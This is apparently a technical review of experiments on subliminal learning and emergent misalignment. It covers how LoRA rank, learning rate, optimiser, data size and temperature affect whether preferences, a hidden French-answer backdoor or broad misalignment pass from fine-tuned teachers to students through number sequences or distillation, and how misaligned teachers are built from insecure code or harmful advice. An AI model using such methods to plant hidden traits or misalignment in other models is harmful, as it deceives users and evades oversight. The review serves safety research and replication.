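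The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about the best rank. The text gives rank 64 as the peak for eagles, and a figure caption gives the same rank for owls and wolves. In the tables, only owls peak at rank 64. Eagles peak at rank 128, where the rate is twice that at rank 64, and wolves peak at rank 32. A second appendix table has exactly the same eagle numbers, so it probably reports the same runs and isn't independent confirmation.

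A single unusual data set cannot explain the 71.9% if the figure averages six data seeds, the paper's default. At least four of the six students must then have scored above 35.3%, because three at 100% and three at 35.3% would average only about 68%. The text may contain a mistake, or the figure may show different runs from the tables. A replicator should test eagles at both ranks and state which published number each result is meant to match.

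The full fine-tuning result is harder to check because the paper lists only one learning rate, 0.0002, and gives no separate rate for full fine-tuning. If the group also used 0.0002 there, it was 20 times the rate that Blank and colleagues chose when they fully fine-tuned students of steered teachers.

### A learning rate for each rank

Using one learning rate for every rank looks like a fair comparison, but it gives the adapters first steps of very different sizes. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values. Consider one training example whose input to the layer is *x*. Adam's first step changes each entry of B by about the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the loss. The resulting change in the layer's output is proportional to

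(α/r) · η · Σ|(Ax)ᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the *r* entries of Ax. These entries are of similar size, so the sum grows in proportion to *r*, and the whole expression grows in proportion to αη. When α equals *r*, a rank-8 adapter therefore takes a first step eight times as large as a rank-1 adapter. Later steps are more complicated, because A changes too and different examples pull in different directions. Still, the calculation suggests that the rank-1 students in the sweep may simply have learned too slowly.

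Feng and colleagues tested this by tuning the learning rate separately at each rank. The rise at low ranks disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. Transfer also fell as rank increased for owls, dogs and dolphins, although dolphins had shown no effect in the earlier sweep. The learning rate may not be the only reason the dolphin result changed. The dolphin students also had more data and a different test, which counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers.

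These figures are best cases, because the group chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer. Someone fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes would be more likely to choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues did this, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank. A report should therefore state both the learning rate and how the group chose it, because "tuned" could describe either procedure and the two lead to opposite conclusions for owls.

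### More examples and stronger penalties

The best rank also depends on the amount of data. Feng and colleagues found that cat preferences barely transferred at rank 32 or above when the student was trained on 10,000 examples. With 500,000 examples, they transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Strong transfer of dog preferences under full fine-tuning required a million examples.

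A replicator who has too few examples cannot make up for it by training longer. In one test, the group trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples, or about 6,060 updates at a batch size of 66. The high-rank students still showed less transfer than students trained for two passes over 25,800 examples, or about 780 updates.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* provides separate evidence that data size matters. Its experiments used rank-8 adapters on Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, and measured how far training on numbers moved the model's internal representation of unrelated images towards the teacher's favourite thing. The average shift for animals and colours grew from 0.81% of the full distance with 10,000 sequences to 5.44% with 100,000.

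Feng and colleagues offer one explanation for the effects of both rank and the amount of data. A student can fit a small data set by memorising individual sequences, or by learning a general change that makes all the teacher's sequences more probable. A low-rank adapter has less capacity to memorise, and more examples are harder to memorise, so both should favour the general change, which carries the trait.

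If this is right, a penalty on large weights should have the same effect, even at a high rank. The group tested one that shrinks every adapter entry after each update, using the rule

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 student never named cats without the penalty and named them in 78% of answers with it. The penalty also concentrated the student's weight changes in little more than one direction per matrix. These results are good support for the explanation, because the rank and the data stayed the same.

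The values of λ ranged from 10 to 1,000. Weight decay follows the same rule but is typically about 0.01, so ordinary differences in weight decay between two groups are unlikely to explain a failed replication, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Whether subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact

Transfer does not require LoRA, so the "artifact" claim is wrong if that is what it means. Feng and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with the usual prompted teacher, once they had enough data. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt obtained it with only 10,000 sequences by steering the teacher instead of prompting it, and their result held in four language models. Feng and colleagues repeated that experiment in Qwen for three animals, with one seed each, and the fully fine-tuned students again acquired the preference.

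Transfer also occurs without LoRA in small image networks, as in the experiments of Brockers and colleagues, but this is weaker evidence about language models because the student networks match the teacher's outputs directly. The original GPT-4.1 nano results are not evidence about whether transfer depends on LoRA, because OpenAI's training procedure is unknown.

A narrower version of the claim has strong support. With a prompted teacher and 10,000 to 26,000 number sequences, three groups found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues found none in any of three language models. Most published experiments use data sets of about this size, so the choice between a low-rank adapter and full fine-tuning can determine whether any transfer occurs in them.

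Rank 1 isn't always best either. Feng and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the teacher answer in French when a question contained a female name. It transferred most strongly at ranks 3 to 8. Another teacher's letter-counting skill transferred about equally well at ranks 1 to 128. They suggest that more complex traits need more directions in the adapter. Each test used only one teacher, so the best rank could instead depend on the rank of the teacher's adapter.

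### The disagreement over optimisers

The optimiser turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, while Adam and its variant AdamW rescale the step for each weight. Four groups have compared SGD with one of these on language models:

| Group | Teacher | Result with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | Transfer similar to AdamW |
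| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Transfer, after a search for suitable settings |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | Transfer with 100,000 unique examples, but not with 10,000 repeated ones |

Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the positive result of Nief and colleagues using the same settings. They also raised SGD's learning rate until its training loss was close to Adam's and still found no transfer, so slow learning alone does not explain the failure.

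Their own explanation is that a few adapter weights have very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates and mask the weak signal that carries the trait. To test this, they ran Adam for one pass, saved its scaling factor for each weight, and applied these factors in a new SGD run. They then kept only the smallest 10% of the factors, which belong to the weights with the largest gradients, and replaced the rest with one average value. Transfer still occurred, so shrinking the updates to those few weights was enough.

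Feng and colleagues' result shows that this restraint helps but is not strictly necessary. They compared rank-8 students after about 4,500 updates. SGD transferred the preference from 100,000 unique examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated 30 times, whereas AdamW transferred it even from the repeated examples. Their SGD runs needed a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the AdamW rate.

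So the positive SGD result of Nief and colleagues has no independent confirmation for a prompted teacher and 10,000 examples. Their list of settings gives a learning rate only for AdamW. The SGD rate would be the first thing to look for in their code, because it can't be inferred from the AdamW rate.

### Teacher temperature and batch size

The teacher's temperature affects the data before the student's training begins. At temperature *T*, the teacher chooses token *i* with probability

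pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the model's score for that token. As *T* approaches zero, the teacher always picks its most probable token. Nief and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred best with this deterministic sampling, while the eagle preference transferred better at higher temperatures.

They suggest that the best temperature depends on how confident the teacher is at the positions where its trait changes its choice of digit. Suppose that only the digits 4 and 6 are plausible at some position:

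| Probability of 4 without the trait | Probability of 4 with the trait | Change in the data at T = 1 | Change in the data near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 51% | 2 percentage points | From always 6 to always 4 |
| 70% | 60% | 10 percentage points | None |

Deterministic sampling greatly amplifies the first difference and hides the second. If the cat prompt mostly causes differences of the first kind and the eagle prompt mostly causes differences of the second, the two animals would need different sampling temperatures. Nobody has yet checked this against the teachers' probabilities.

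A report should give separate temperatures for data generation and evaluation, along with any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Feng and colleagues, for example, evaluated students at temperature 1 but kept the model's default nucleus sampling, which removes the least probable tokens. They also point out that the completions released by Blank and colleagues came from shared random seeds. They repeated their test of training for many passes, using independently sampled data instead, and reached similar conclusions.

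Nief and colleagues varied batch size only at rank 8, and its effect was similarly inconsistent. Changing the batch size usually changes the number of updates too. Three passes over 10,000 examples take about 455 updates with a batch of 66 but 3,750 with a batch of 8. Unless researchers hold the number of updates fixed, they cannot tell whether the batch size itself is responsible.

### What a null result at rank 8 shows

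A model that shows no transfer at rank 8 may still show it with other settings. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a kangaroo preference in Qwen, but Feng and colleagues obtained it in both of their training seeds at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate. Transfer sometimes occurs only within a narrow range of learning rates, so even a test at several ranks may miss it.

Experiments on Llama 3 models show how much a transfer result can depend on the procedure. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at any rank for cats, eagles or wolves, whereas Blank and colleagues report transfer in the same model under their own settings. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by steering the teacher.

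The data can also contain a trait that the student fails to learn. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, rank-8 students built on these two Llama models hardly changed after ten passes over the data. But a method that searches for a prompt to explain the numbers could approximately recover the teacher's system prompt from data sets that had produced no transfer. Such a null result is therefore weak evidence that the data is safe, because another training procedure might bring out the trait.

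The same caution applies to Ministral, which van der Weijden and colleagues tested only at rank 8 and one learning rate. A better test would use perhaps four ranks and four learning rates, with one student and one control student for each combination, or 32 students in total. Nief and colleagues report an average of just under an hour per experiment for models of similar size, so this would take roughly 32 GPU-hours. The test should also include a steered teacher, since steering has produced transfer in models where prompting failed.

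If each of the 16 combinations had an independent 5% chance of appearing to show transfer by luck, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56%. The group should therefore repeat any promising combination on newly generated data before claiming an effect.

Some null results persist under better tests. A leopard preference still did not transfer reliably in Qwen2.5 after Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate at rank 1. That is much stronger evidence than a single failure at rank 8, but it covers only one rank and one model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, an image generator used a Qwen3-VL leopard student, trained on 100,000 sequences, to read its prompts. When asked for "a spotted animal", the generator drew leopards 9.4 percentage points more often.

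### Why rank and alpha are not enough

Even a paper that gives both rank and α can leave the adapter's scale unclear. Standard LoRA multiplies BA by α/r. A variant called rank-stabilised LoRA multiplies it by α/√r instead, so that the adapter's contribution does not shrink too much at high ranks. For "rank 32, alpha 64", the standard multiplier is 64/32 = 2, while the rank-stabilised one is 64/√32, or about 11.3. Other common settings show how misleading the two numbers can be:

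| Rank | Alpha | Standard multiplier | Rank-stabilised multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 32 | 64 | 2 | 11.3 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 | 11.3 |

With Adam, raising the multiplier from 2 to 11.3 makes the first update change the model's output about 5.7 times as much, similar to raising the learning rate by that factor. This could matter a lot for a trait that transfers only within a narrow range of learning rates. The choice of formula would also change what a rank sweep measures. If α equals *r*, the standard multiplier is 1 at every rank, but the rank-stabilised one rises from 1 at rank 1 to 22.6 at rank 512. Nief and colleagues print the standard formula, which removes the ambiguity for their experiments.

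### Settings to report, in order of demonstrated effect

The order below is approximate, because the studies used different animals and several settings affect one another. The first three effects are too close in size to rank with confidence.

| Setting | Largest effect shown |
|---|---|
| Rank, or full fine-tuning | Cat rate of 87% at rank 1 and 3% under full fine-tuning |
| Number of unique examples | Full fine-tuning fails with 25,800 and works with 500,000 |
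| Weight penalty | Cat rate at rank 128 rises from 0% to about 80% |
| Learning rate | Rank 1 goes from very weak transfer to the strongest of any rank |
| Optimiser | With 10,000 repeated examples, AdamW transfers the trait and SGD does not |
| Passes over the data | A peacock preference transfers after 10 passes but not after 2 |
| Teacher temperature | The best value differs between cats and eagles |
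| Batch size | Inconsistent effects, tested only at rank 8 |

Authors should list every learning rate they tried, including those that produced no transfer or incoherent answers. They should also give the number of unique examples, the number of passes over the data and the total number of updates. They should report the adapter's multiplier as a number, along with the formula that produced it.

None of these studies includes an animal experiment that isolates the effect of standard versus rank-stabilised scaling, the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up period, dropout within the adapter, which weight matrices receive an adapter, or the number format used in training. Authors should record these settings too, because any of them could explain a failed replication and saving the complete training configuration takes almost no effort.

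## Replications of emergent misalignment and the documentation of fine-tuned teachers

When the trait is misalignment, adapter settings matter in training both the teacher and its students. Groups usually make a misaligned teacher by training an adapter on narrow harmful data and relying on emergent misalignment to make the model broadly misaligned. Whether this works is itself an experimental result, which may depend on the seed, rank and learning rate used for the teacher. A replicator who follows the same procedure may get a teacher that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally, and its students would then have no broad misalignment to pick up.

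### Insecure code in GPT-4o and 12 open models

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and added a control model trained on secure code. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers scored below 30 on a 100-point alignment scale, compared with 0.2% of the control's. This confirms the effect, though at less than half the original rate of about 20%.

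They then trained 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each adapter had rank 32 and an α of 64. Training made one pass over 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which took 43 updates. In the test, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each. One was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table gives the control's average score minus the insecure-code model's, for two training seeds. The p-value is below 0.01 unless the table gives another figure.

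| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 | Inconsistent |

None of the other seven models became significantly less aligned than its control, although Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed. The main finding is therefore that 2 of the 12 models showed consistent misalignment and 3 showed inconsistent misalignment.

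That count depends heavily on the significance test. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the threshold with a difference of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B passed it easily with 1.02. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base failed with a larger difference than either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of the scores can hardly exceed 5, so with 720 completions per model the standard error of the difference is at most

√(25/720 + 25/720) ≈ 0.26.

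A difference of 1.34 would then be five standard errors from zero, with a tiny p-value. The reported p-value of 0.205 suggests that the test used far fewer completions, perhaps under 50 for at least one of the two models. The most likely reason is that Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions marked as code, which models trained on code often produce. The first DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run is therefore better described as inconclusive than as a failure. By effect size alone, 4 of the 12 models shifted by about one point or more with both seeds.

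Misalignment also appeared only after a model had learned most of the coding task. At the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment, the seven misaligned runs had on average made 93% of their progress towards writing insecure code. This checkpoint came at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 32 of 40 for Qwen3-30B-Base. If the Qwen run had ended at step 32, because of a larger batch or a smaller data set, it would have produced a teacher with the narrow skill and no detectable broad misalignment. The exact steps are a little uncertain because the paper describes checkpoints every five steps but lists only multiples of four for these runs.

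### Why other groups find the effect more widely

Two models out of 12 seems hard to reconcile with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues cite that paper in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) as evidence that the effect is robust across model families, sizes and training methods, and appears even with rank-1 adapters.

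Differences in the training data probably explain most of the clash. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* that Turner and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. The harm is plain in the text of these examples, whereas an insecure program shows no sign of harmful intent. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their own 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark with the same judge. Chua and colleagues, whose work they cite, found a similar contrast within Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after medical training and never after training on insecure code.

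The medical result may overstate how broad the misalignment was, because the benchmark has a category on human safety and welfare, which is close to the subject of the training data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

The learning rate is another plausible cause. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate, the gap between the insecure-code model and its control shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, but the model kept 97.7% of its insecure coding skill. Confirming that a new teacher writes insecure code therefore doesn't show that it is misaligned.

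For the open models, they chose each learning rate by "established scaling heuristics" but do not list the values. This omission weakens one of their main conclusions, that larger models are more susceptible. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and effect was 0.67. But if the learning rate changed with the model, readers cannot tell how much of that correlation is due to size.

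The paper also leaves the adapter's scale unclear. It describes rank 32 and α 64 as matching the original configuration, and Drake and Eberstadt report that the original work on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used the rank-stabilised formula. If Schreiber and Goldstein used the standard one, their multiplier was 2 instead of 11.3. With only 43 updates, the smaller multiplier could have meant that training ended before misalignment appeared in some models. A batch size of 16 would have given 338 updates from the same examples, and some of the seven unaffected models might have changed during that longer run.

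The choice of metric matters less. The usual measure, which both Betley and colleagues and Turner and colleagues use, is the proportion of answers that score below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein compare average scores instead, but counting low-scoring completions gave the same classification in all 23 of their runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also use different questions from the original eight, which Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results.

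The effect of the judge is harder to rule out. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini agreed only moderately on 100 completions, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is a common minimum. The paper uses the same 100 completions to argue that its findings do not depend on the judge, but the sample cannot show this. Both judges rated its insecure-code completions as *more* aligned on average, by 1.04 and 0.54 points. Because the sample deliberately balances high and low scores, this is not evidence for or against the main result. The judge cannot explain the contrast between code and medical advice, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored both.

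### Low-rank and full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, keeping the insecure-code data, prompt template and starting weights fixed. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after training with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in the pretrained-only model and held across four training seeds.

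A poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the null result. The full fine-tuning runs covered three learning rates, with one to three passes over the data, and none produced misalignment in more than 1.6% of coherent prose answers. A positive control repeated the original recipe for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In that control, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%), which is compatible with the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported.

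Within LoRA, a higher rank gave less misalignment:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so a group that uses a smaller model to save compute could fail to produce a misaligned teacher. Bad medical advice is a safer choice of training data. Full fine-tuning on it produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time at 32B and 24% at 7B, compared with about 1% for good medical advice at 32B.

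Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a misaligned "persona" already in the model. To test this, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and measured whether training moved the model along it. The cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. These results fit the behaviour well, but they come from one model family. For a replicator, this means that two teachers trained on identical data can both learn the task and still differ in the trait that students are meant to receive.

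The template matters for teachers too. The insecure-code adapter gave 4.8% misaligned answers with a plain-text template and 2.1% with Qwen's own chat format.

### Eight models, thirteen data sets and one seed

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful data sets, making 104 adapters. All had rank 32, an α of 64, rank-stabilised scaling and a learning rate of 0.00001. The evaluation covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and leaves out questions from the subject of the training data. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini, score the answers. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, the shift is

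Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model shows the behaviour every time. This scale can make a change look larger than it is when the behaviour was already common. Gemma-4-31B had a deception shift of 0.425, for example. Since the untrained models' deception rates lay between 46% and 70%, the actual increase was probably between 13 and 23 percentage points.

Insecure code again worked poorly for making a misaligned teacher. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, compared with 0.18 for incorrect financial advice. But the insecure-code models did shift by 0.18 in discrimination. A group that screened its teacher with only the eight questions would miss this shift and might not test its students for discrimination.

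A single misalignment rate is generally a poor description of a teacher. Among pairs of adapters with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They showed no clear relationship with model size, which conflicts with the correlation of 0.90 that Schreiber and Goldstein report for medical advice. Different model families could explain the disagreement, as could this benchmark's use of the same learning rate for every model. The largest model in the benchmark has 70 billion parameters, so the benchmark does not test the claim that insecure code has a consistent effect only above 200 billion.

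Its ranking of individual models is less certain than the published intervals suggest. Each model was trained on each data set only once, so the intervals reflect the choice of evaluation questions but not variation between training runs. That variation can be large, as the two Llama-3.1-70B runs show.

The null result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the adapter rather than from any resistance in the model. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, and the adapter did not change the components that take its place in the other 48. A report on a fine-tuned teacher therefore has to list the weight matrices that the adapter changes, because an adapter described only as "LoRA, rank 32" can cover much less of one model than of another.

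Domingues and colleagues also trained control models, using the same prompts with harmless answers for 12 of the 13 data sets. These controls barely shifted. The remaining data set is insecure code, whose usual control, secure code, shares less than 5% of its prompts.

Researchers should also test the control teacher, since it may be misaligned too. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time after training on *secure* code. If such a model generates the control students' training data, the comparison could understate the transfer.

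### A well-documented teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe in detail how they made their misaligned teachers and measured the result. They trained LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 12 narrow data sets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each set has 4,100 training examples and 400 evaluation examples, split with a data seed of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the examples at temperature 1.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered them for harmfulness and coherence, with a looser threshold for summaries.

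Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the trained models' answers, at temperature 0. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. On a sample of 400 answers, a human annotator agreed with the judge 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task. The released code includes the prompts for writing and judging the examples.

The paper also explains how it counts refusals, a detail that is easy to leave out. Askin and colleagues exclude refusals from the total, while Drake and Eberstadt divide by all sampled answers. If a teacher refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives 10 misaligned answers, the first method gives a misalignment rate of 20% and the second gives 10%, even though the model and thresholds are the same.

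Students started from the same aligned model as their teacher and learned in one of three ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, they trained on the teacher's text. In off-policy distillation, they matched the teacher's full next-token probabilities at each position in that text. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the text itself and the teacher only scored it. With π_s and π_T for the student's and teacher's probabilities, this last method minimises

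E[Σ log π_s(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) − log π_T(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)],

where the average is over texts *x* that the student writes. The student thus learns to avoid tokens that it finds much more likely than the teacher does, without ever training on a word the teacher wrote.

Misalignment transferred by all three methods. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before training, and its teachers averaged 83.3%. The students' rates depended strongly on the training material:

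| Training method | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics runs used 7,500 samples per pass over the data and the everyday-request runs used only 1,200, so a lack of data does not explain the smaller effect in mathematics. These results may be close to best cases, because the group tuned the learning rate for each method and reported the best run. The paper also reports 28.0% for what appears to be the same condition as the 31.8%, so the exact value is uncertain.

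Filtering did little to stop on-policy transfer. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed the misaligned texts before training. This discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, yet students reached similar rates of misalignment.

Distillation also makes it possible to change the teacher and the data separately, because one model can write the answers while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues did this with two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries:

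| Teacher | Model that wrote the answers | Student's rate on medical tutoring | Student's average over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher changed the result greatly, while changing the source of the answers hardly affected it. The group concludes that the teacher determines where misalignment transfers and the data determine how much. The first claim has good support, but the second is too simple, because in these runs the teacher also affected the amount of transfer far more than the data did. Transfer averaged about 52% with one teacher and 15% with the other. The data mattered more when the group replaced everyday requests with mathematics.

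A replication therefore has to test students on the kind of task that made the teacher misaligned. The same group found that misalignment from direct fine-tuning spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks, and transfer to students followed the same pattern. A replicator who tested the sports-summary teacher's students only on medical tutoring would find rates of 5% to 8.5% and might wrongly conclude that nothing had transferred.

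### What a released adapter settles

Another group can use the original teacher if they have its adapter, but must train a new one if they have only a written recipe. This matters most when training succeeds with some seeds and not others. Suppose the recipe produces a misaligned teacher half the time, and 80% of attempts to transfer the trait from such a teacher succeed. A replication from the recipe then succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. Five out of six failures would happen because the new teacher wasn't misaligned, so they would provide no evidence about transfer. With the original adapter, only 20% of attempts would fail, all at the transfer stage.

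Testing a retrained teacher before using it would catch most bad ones, but it wouldn't show how to fix them. The replicating group would still have to work out whether the problem was an unlucky seed, the wrong learning rate or an incomplete recipe.

The released files also contain details missing from the text. In the common format from Hugging Face's PEFT library, a configuration file next to the weights records the rank, α, the scaling formula and the matrices that the adapter modifies. Such a file would show which formula Schreiber and Goldstein used. Other researchers can also test the original teacher with new questions, different system prompts or another judge to check whether a disputed misalignment rate comes from the model or from how the first group measured it.

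A fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter teacher takes up about 64 gigabytes, but an adapter is small enough to share easily. OpenAI's customers cannot release a GPT-4o teacher they have fine-tuned.

Where the risk of misuse is acceptable, authors should publish the control teacher's adapter as well, and name the exact revision of the base model, because loading an adapter onto a different checkpoint from the one it was trained on produces a different teacher. They should also release the adapters from seeds that failed to produce misalignment, so that others can study why the same recipe had different results.

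An adapter cannot replace the training recipe, because it does not show how reliably the training produces such a teacher. The adapter files also usually omit the data, the learning rate and the number of updates. If students of the released teacher become misaligned but another research group cannot train its own teacher, the transfer claim still holds. The failure instead casts doubt on the description of the teacher's training or on how often that training works.

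## Deciding whether a transfer result has replicated

Two runs of a transfer experiment rarely give the same percentage, even when a second group uses the original teacher, code and settings. To judge whether its result agrees with the original, that group needs to know how much results normally vary between runs. Published error bars can greatly understate this variation, depending on which random seeds the researchers changed.

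### Data seeds and training seeds

Nief and colleagues varied both the data seed and the training seed in Qwen and found that the data seed, which fixes the number sequences the teacher writes, explains most of the variation in transfer. They show this in a figure but don't give a percentage. van der Weijden and colleagues kept the data seed fixed and varied the training seed across five students per trait. Their 95% intervals therefore cover differences in the adapter's starting values, the order of the examples and the sampling of answers, but not the variation from having the same teacher write a new set of numbers.

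Suppose a group generates *m* data sets and trains *n* students on each. The average result then has a variance of

σ_D²/m + σ_S²/(mn),

where σ_D is the spread between data sets and σ_S is the spread between students trained on the same data. If σ_D is 10 percentage points and σ_S is 4, two designs with five students each compare as follows:

| Design | Typical 95% margin | Actual standard error |
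|---|---|---|
| One data set, five students | ±5 points | 10.2 points |
| Five data sets, one student each | ±13 points | 4.8 points |

The design with the narrower interval gives the less reliable estimate. Its interval would contain the true average only about a third of the time. Using five data sets takes little extra work, because the group trains the same number of students and only has to generate more numbers.

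It is unclear why data sets from one teacher differ so much. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* treats the teacher as essentially a random network. On that view, two statistically similar data sets need not give a student the same trait. Tang and colleagues report evidence against this, at least for Pythia. They replaced the teacher's sequences with synthetic ones that kept only part of the original data, and in four comparisons on one Pythia model, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference. The statistics of the numbers can therefore carry much of the trait in that model. Nobody has run the same test on Qwen with a prompted teacher, where the data seed is known to matter.

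Evaluation questions are another source of variation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.25% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.25% to 11.75%, because the analysis resamples whole clusters of evaluation items instead of single answers. The published rates are all multiples of 0.25%, so each model probably gave 400 answers. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 2.3% to 6.2%, a third as wide.

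*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) accounts for variation in both its questions and its harmful examples. Its experiments put the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and at first they all used the same set of eight. A follow-up drew ten separate sets and asked 64 questions with each. For financial advice, presenting the examples as a conversation produced 30.0 percentage points more misalignment than presenting the same content as documents, with an interval of 19.8 to 41.1 points from resampling both the questions and the example sets. A transfer study could resample questions and data seeds in the same way.

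The follow-up also used a sign-flip test, which shows how many data seeds a transfer study needs. If a trait does not transfer, the difference between the trait student and its control is equally likely to be positive or negative. With five data seeds there are 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so even five positive differences give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. With six data seeds, the default used by Nief and colleagues, the p-value can be as low as 2/64, or 0.03.

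### Percentage points and log-odds

The choice of measure can change which of two effects looks larger. The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. van der Weijden and colleagues use the log-odds ratio, which for a rate that goes from p₀ to p₁ is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].

The first two rows below are results from earlier sections, and the last two are invented for comparison.

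| Change in rate | Percentage points | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% to 78% (Donald Trump) | 77.9 | 8.7 |
| 9.5% to 39% (cats) | 29.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.02% to 0.12% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 90% to 99% | 9.0 | 2.4 |

The paper gives the Trump figure as about 8.6, probably because it used unrounded rates. The two real cases also use different baselines. The Trump result compares the student with a control student, while the cat result compares the student with the untrained model.

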